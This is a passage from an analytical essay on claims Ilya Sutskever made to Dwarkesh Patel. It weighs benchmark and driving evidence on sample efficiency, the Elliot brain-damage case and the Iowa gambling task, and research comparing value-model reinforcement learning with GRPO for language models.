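| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Vision may also explain much of people's original lead. *DiG-bench* (2026) recreated the logic of five of the public games as text, as closely as possible. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.40% on the original benchmark, now needed a median of 24 steps per level, against 23 for people, and a mean of 29, against 47. If that result holds for the other games, people did better in March largely because of the visual and spatial prior that Sutskever attributes to evolution. But some of the puzzles are inherently spatial and became easier as text. The foundation disagrees that perception was the obstacle. It found that Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game when researchers gave it a purpose-built harness and the same grid as input, though it stayed at 0% on another game with the same harness.

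The scores could also overstate how well models learn if companies trained them on similar games. The foundation believes this happened with its two earlier benchmarks. While solving one of those puzzles, Gemini 3 Deep Think called the number 3 green and 6 magenta. This matches the benchmark's colour code, but nothing in the prompt mentioned colours. For ARC-AGI-3 the foundation kept most games private and made them unlike the public ones, which makes such training less useful but doesn't rule it out.

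*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry that learns the test games without training a model on them. The agent runs an open model on a single graphics card. It tries a few actions at a time and records confirmed rules and rejected guesses in files it can consult later. It scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard. The design is specific to this benchmark, so a person supplied some of the strategy that a human player would have to find alone.

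These results support Amodei on one narrow point, because the best models now learn an unfamiliar game from about as few actions as people do, or fewer. The results don't show that models learn efficiently overall, since a person can play the same games without first reading trillions of words. The models' thinking is also expensive. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 for a game designed to take a person 20 minutes at most.

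### Ten hours behind the wheel

Driving is Sutskever's example of fast learning in the physical world. He cited LeCun's remark that children learn to drive after 10 hours of practice and said it was true. He attributes this partly to drivers' own sense of how badly they are doing.

Ten hours of practice is enough to control a car with an adult in the next seat, but not to drive safely alone. Many US states require about 50 hours of supervised practice first. Even then, drivers aged 16 to 19 have almost three times the fatal crash rate per mile of drivers aged 20 and over, according to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. This is partly because teenagers take more risks. But crash rates also fall steeply over the first months of driving alone, when a driver hardly gets any older, so inexperience must account for a good part of the difference.

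The claim about sample efficiency still holds easily after the correction. Suppose a person needs 1,000 hours of driving to become safe. By 2019, software from the driverless taxi company Waymo had driven 10 billion miles in simulation, or 400 million hours at 25 miles an hour. Waymo may not have needed all of those miles, and a teenager already has 16 years of experience seeing and moving, but neither comes close to accounting for a 400,000-fold difference.

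People's advantage in learning does not extend to robustness, because their performance is easily disrupted. Poor sleep, alcohol or a buzzing phone can impair even a driver with decades of practice, but none of these affects a computer. Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 found 82% fewer injury crashes than among comparable human drivers, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026). The comparison is Waymo's own, but the difference is large. Waymo's system needed vastly more practice than a person does, but it is now safer on the roads where it operates.

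Yet on 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several of them drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo, which reported no collisions or injuries, then paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide. Most new drivers would have understood why the patrol cars were there, even if they had never seen a road closed that way. Sutskever had this kind of robustness in mind. Injury rates mostly reflect ordinary driving, so a car that handles strange situations badly can still have an excellent record if those situations are rare or if its mistakes in them don't hurt anyone.

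## Emotions as a built-in value function

When Patel asked whether pre-training does for a model what evolution did for people, Sutskever described a man he had read about who lost all emotion after brain damage. The man was still articulate, could solve little puzzles and seemed fine on tests, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever took this as a hint that evolution built something into people that lets them act effectively. He thought a model might get the same thing from pre-training, but that this was not obvious.

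Sutskever named nobody, but the story resembles that of EVR, an accountant whom Paul Eslinger and the neurologist Antonio Damasio described in 1985. Damasio later made him famous as Elliot. When EVR was 35, surgeons removed a benign tumour and tissue from the lower and middle parts of both frontal lobes. His IQ stayed well above average, but he lost one job after another, went bankrupt in a venture with a disreputable partner, and divorced twice. Choosing a restaurant could take him hours, because he compared menus and seating plans and drove to each place to see how busy it was.

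Sutskever's version gives a different cause for the brain damage and has the man struggling to choose socks rather than a restaurant, but these differences are minor. More importantly, Damasio described Elliot's emotions as muted, not absent, and the 1985 paper was mainly about Elliot's judgement and conduct. Damasio's later work introduced the idea that Elliot chose badly because he felt too little, which is an interpretation of the case.

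In a later test, Elliot was given awkward social situations on paper. He could list the options and predict their consequences as well as healthy people could, but he then remarked that he still wouldn't know what to do. This makes the comparison with a value function attractive, because he could apparently predict where each option led but couldn't judge which one was better.

### The gambling task

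In 1994 Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues turned this problem into a card game, now called the Iowa gambling task. A player starts with $2,000 of play money and draws 100 cards from four decks, without knowing how many draws there will be. Each card pays $100 in two of the decks and $50 in the other two, but some cards also carry a penalty. Ten cards from a $100 deck bring in $1,000 but cost $1,250 in penalties, a net loss of $250. Ten cards from a $50 deck bring in $500 and cost $250, a net gain of $250. Healthy players gradually moved to the $50 decks, while patients with damage like EVR's kept preferring the $100 decks.

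In a 1997 version, the researchers measured how much players' skin sweated and regularly stopped the game to ask what they had understood. The ten healthy players began to sweat more when about to draw from a bad deck, and began to avoid those decks, before they could explain why. None of the six patients developed this sweating response. Three of them worked out which decks were bad but still drew from them. Damasio explains this by proposing that a bodily reaction marks an option as good or bad and steers the choice, even before conscious reasoning.

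Tiago Maia and James McClelland challenged the last part in 2004. They asked healthy players more detailed questions and found that those who chose well could nearly always say which decks were better. If players already know that much, an unconscious feeling need not be guiding them. That doesn't explain the patients' bad choices, but Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah suggested a reason in 2005. In the original game, the bad decks pay well for the first few cards, so players have to give up an early preference for them. When Fellows and Farah rearranged the cards so that losses came early, patients with similar damage did about as well as healthy people, so their main difficulty may have been unlearning that preference.

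These patients can't show whether losing emotion caused their bad decisions or the same brain damage caused both, because the two problems appeared together. Neurons in this part of a monkey's brain respond to how much the animal values the drinks on offer, so an injury there could disrupt the comparison of options directly and dull emotion separately. Patients with pure autonomic failure offer a cleaner test of the bodily reaction, since their frontal lobes are intact but their bodies no longer produce normal sweating or changes in heart rate. They played the gambling game normally in a 2004 study by Heims and colleagues. They still had emotions, so this counts against the need for bodily signals more than against the need for feeling.

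Elliot's case is therefore good evidence that weighing options requires an ability that intelligence tests don't measure, but much weaker evidence that emotion provides that ability.

### Reward, value and emotion

Reward is the score a learner receives, and value is an estimate of the reward still to come. An emotion is a state of body and mind, such as fear or pride, that changes what someone notices, remembers and wants to do. In chess, the reward comes when the game is won, the value is the estimated chance of winning from the current position, and the emotion might be a player's dismay at losing a queen. Sutskever explained value functions to Patel by pointing out that a player who loses a piece can know the move was bad without finishing the game.

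The value function V(s) is the expected future reward from state s. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, V(s) is the probability of success from that state. It depends on who continues from there, since a strong mathematician is more likely than a weak one to complete a half-finished proof.

A value function makes it possible to score a single step by how much the estimate changes:

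δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward received on that step, s′ is the state after it, and γ is the discount factor on later rewards, usually 1 for language models. Suppose a model rates its line of proof at 0.6, then finds that the line is a dead end and rates it at 0.1. The model has received no reward yet, so δ = 0 + 0.1 − 0.6 = −0.5. The training procedure can discourage that line without waiting for the model to write out a wrong answer.

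Suppose the model's estimate starts at 0.4, rises to 0.6 after a good first step, and falls to 0.1 after the bad turn, and the attempt then fails with a score of 0. The three signals are +0.2, −0.5 and −0.1. They add up to −0.4, which is the final score minus the starting estimate. The value function divides this shortfall among the steps without adding any reward overall, so the good first step gets credit even though the attempt failed.

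*Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case with almost the same numbers, in which a model was looking for the point where two curves have parallel tangents. The paper's value model rated the correct opening at 0.6. The rating fell to 0.1 after the model solving the problem wrongly dismissed a valid solution.

There is also good evidence of something like δ in the brain. In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz and colleagues recorded dopamine neurons in monkeys. The neurons fired when juice arrived unexpectedly. Once a signal reliably predicted the juice, they fired at the signal instead, and they fired less than usual if the juice then didn't come. These recordings are better evidence than Elliot's case for Sutskever's view that people have a value function, though they provide little evidence about emotion.

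### Training on the final score alone

Sutskever said that value functions did not play a very prominent role in current training. The best-known alternative is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1. The model attempts the same problem several times, and each attempt gets a score relative to the group:

A = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation

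Suppose 2 of 8 attempts succeed. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433, so a success gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and a failure gets about −0.58. Every step of an attempt receives the same number, so an excellent first half of a failed proof gets −0.58, and a dead end in a successful proof gets +1.73. Over many attempts these errors tend to average out, because good steps appear more often in successes. If all eight attempts fail, the model learns nothing from the problem.

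*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that an early version of the model, trained with GRPO using 16 attempts per question, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. DeepSeek gave two reasons for not using a learned value model. Such a model is usually about as large as the one being trained, so it takes a lot of memory and computing power. It must also predict the final result from a partial answer, which is difficult because a reasoning model often revises or contradicts what it wrote earlier. However, DeepSeek found that PPO, an older method with a value model, came close to GRPO on a mathematics test after careful tuning.

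When Patel put the second reason to Sutskever, he said it showed a "lack of faith in deep learning". Sutskever said that such a value function might be difficult to learn but that deep learning could do it, and he fully expected companies to use value functions in future "if not already".

*Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026), a more theoretical paper, argues that GRPO already has at least a partial value function. As training works backward through the network, the weight adjustments carry something like a value signal to earlier steps. If so, this would help explain why such a crude score works on long problems.

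### Later results with learned value models

Sutskever's expectation has held up. Seven months before the interview, *VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reported that a 32-billion-parameter model trained with a learned value function scored 60 on the 2024 AIME. The same base model had scored 47 with GRPO and 50 with DAPO, an improved method. Neither of these uses a value model. With plain PPO, it scored only 5. Most of the difficulty lay in getting the value model started. When the researchers skipped its preliminary training, the score fell to 11.

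Only part of VAPO's 10-point lead over DAPO comes from the value function, since four of VAPO's seven changes to PPO concern other things. Three of those four came from DAPO or GRPO. The fourth trains the model to imitate its own correct answers, and without it VAPO scored 54. This suggests that the value function accounts for about 4 points of the lead.

Results from 2026 show similar, fairly small gains. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared a method that uses a value model with a strengthened version of GRPO. The value-model method scored 97.3 against 93.5 on the 2025 AIME, and 29.8 against 27.0 on a test of repairing real software. It needs only one attempt per problem, so training doesn't have to wait for the slowest attempt in a group. The method was used to train GLM-5.2, a large open model, so value functions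 are now in use, as Sutskever predicted. But *Li²SAO* (2026) points out that the method relies on a pretrained value model that outsiders can't obtain. A reproduction without that model did worse than GRPO on reasoning but better on tasks with many steps.

Poor engineering caused part of the earlier trouble. Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, noticed that common value models could predict a reward above 1 or below 0 even when the true reward was always 0 or 1. Keeping predictions between 0 and 1, along with several other fixes, made training stable. Their method matched or beat a group method that used 16 attempts per problem, while using only one.

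DeepSeek was still right that the prediction itself is hard. Shan and colleagues trained ordinary value models, which make each prediction in a single pass through the network, with between 0.6 billion and 14 billion parameters. The larger ones were hardly more accurate. When the researchers let the value model reason in words first, accuracy improved with size. Training with the reasoning version gave an average score of 51.9 on six mathematics tests, compared with 50.2 for GRPO and 50.4 for an ordinary value model, but each round took about 2.1 times as much computation as standard PPO.

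Another way to make the value model's job easier is to give it the answer. In *Le Critique*, Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026) trained a model to solve Sudoku puzzles one cell at a time and showed the completed grid only to the value model. This helped more on Sudoku than on any of their other tasks. An ordinary value model has to solve much of the puzzle itself to tell whether a move was good. On a task that involved predicting what a program does, their ordinary value model did slightly worse than GRPO. People have no answer key for a career or a marriage, so results that depend on giving the value model the answer are weaker evidence about how a human value function could work.

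### Simple emotions and social desires

Patel was struck that emotions are so useful while being fairly simple to understand. Sutskever agreed that they are simple, perhaps simple enough to map out in full. He argued that this simplicity makes them useful in a very broad range of situations, while a complex mechanism can be very useful in the particular situations it fits. People inherited most of their emotions from earlier mammals, with some later adjustment, and the same emotions still guide them in offices and cities. He admitted that emotions also mislead people. Hunger, if it counts as an emotion, is a poor guide where food is abundant, and he named addiction as an exception to the robustness of the human value function.

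This fits fear of a snarling dog better than a mathematician's unease about a proof. The unease may be a simple feeling, but only someone who has learned a lot of mathematics will feel it at the right line of the proof. Shan and colleagues' results suggest the same, since judging a partial proof well took a large model and a lot of reasoning. A simple emotion can apply widely because the rest of the brain does the complicated work of deciding when to trigger it.

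Another objection to treating emotion as a value function is that an emotion carries more information than one number. Fear and boredom can both mean that things are going badly, but fear makes a person want to get away from something, while boredom makes them want to try something else. Embarrassment can make a speaker realise that a remark was rude. Emotions can also act as rewards, as when someone works for months to feel proud. This is a good objection to equating emotions with a value function, but Sutskever made a weaker claim. He said that there was no great machine-learning analogy for emotions, and that they may modulate the human value function.

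Social desires puzzled him more. Evolution could easily make people want food that smells good, because smell begins with a chemical reaching a sensor, which the genome can connect to the brain's reward system. But no sensor detects good standing in a group. The brain has to infer it from faces, words and memories, yet nearly everyone cares about it, including people with serious emotional problems. Sutskever thinks evolution built in this desire fairly recently.

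Sutskever hypothesized that, since brain regions are in roughly the same place in everyone, evolution might have specified a location and made people care about whatever activity occurs there. Patel objected that in people born blind, other senses take over the visual area. Sutskever then rejected the hypothesis himself, with the stronger counterexample of some children who have half their brain removed and whose missing regions develop in the other half. He called the question a mystery.

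Separating reward from value suggests a partial answer. Evolution may have had to supply only a few crude rewards, such as pleasure at a smile or a gentle touch. A child who learns that praise tends to come before these will begin to value praise, and later whatever earns it, just as Schultz's monkeys came to respond to the signal that preceded the juice. On this account, evolution built in the rewards, and each person learns most of the value function. It is less clear why people with such different childhoods would so reliably come to care about their reputation, which is what impressed Sutskever.

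### Why it is not the missing principle

Sutskever emphasized value functions, but he also said that RL can manage without them, "just more slowly". This is close to a mathematical fact for one common design, which subtracts the value estimate from the actual final score of each attempt. Venkatraman and colleagues explain that the subtraction makes the training updates less noisy without changing their average direction. Running more attempts also reduces the noise.

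*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu et al., 2026), the largest comparison so far, mostly supports his view. It covers more than 1,200 training runs with and without a value model. On long tasks in a computer terminal, runs with a value model scored up to 5.9 points higher when each update used 128 or 512 attempts. With 2,048 attempts, the methods finished within 0.6 points of each other. One version with a value model took 91 GPU-hours to match the result GRPO reached in 342. In 3 of 18 comparisons on simulated control tasks, the value model was still ahead at the largest batch size, but every run had a fixed number of updates, so GRPO might have caught up with more.

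Yet a few minutes after setting this limit, Sutskever said that the value function gives learner drivers a sense of their own mistakes, which lets them improve without a teacher. The two statements are compatible, because learning "more slowly" means having poor sample efficiency. A good enough value function could therefore explain part of the human advantage. But Wei and colleagues measured a saving of about fourfold, and the gap in driving practice is thousands of times larger.

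VAPO's value model first had to be trained on attempts at the same kind of problem it would judge, and the method collapsed without that training. A teenager learning to drive, by contrast, can tell on the first day that the car is too close to the kerb, presumably by generalizing from years of walking, cycling and watching other people drive. Sutskever's explanation works only if the human value function already generalizes well, and he did not say why it does.
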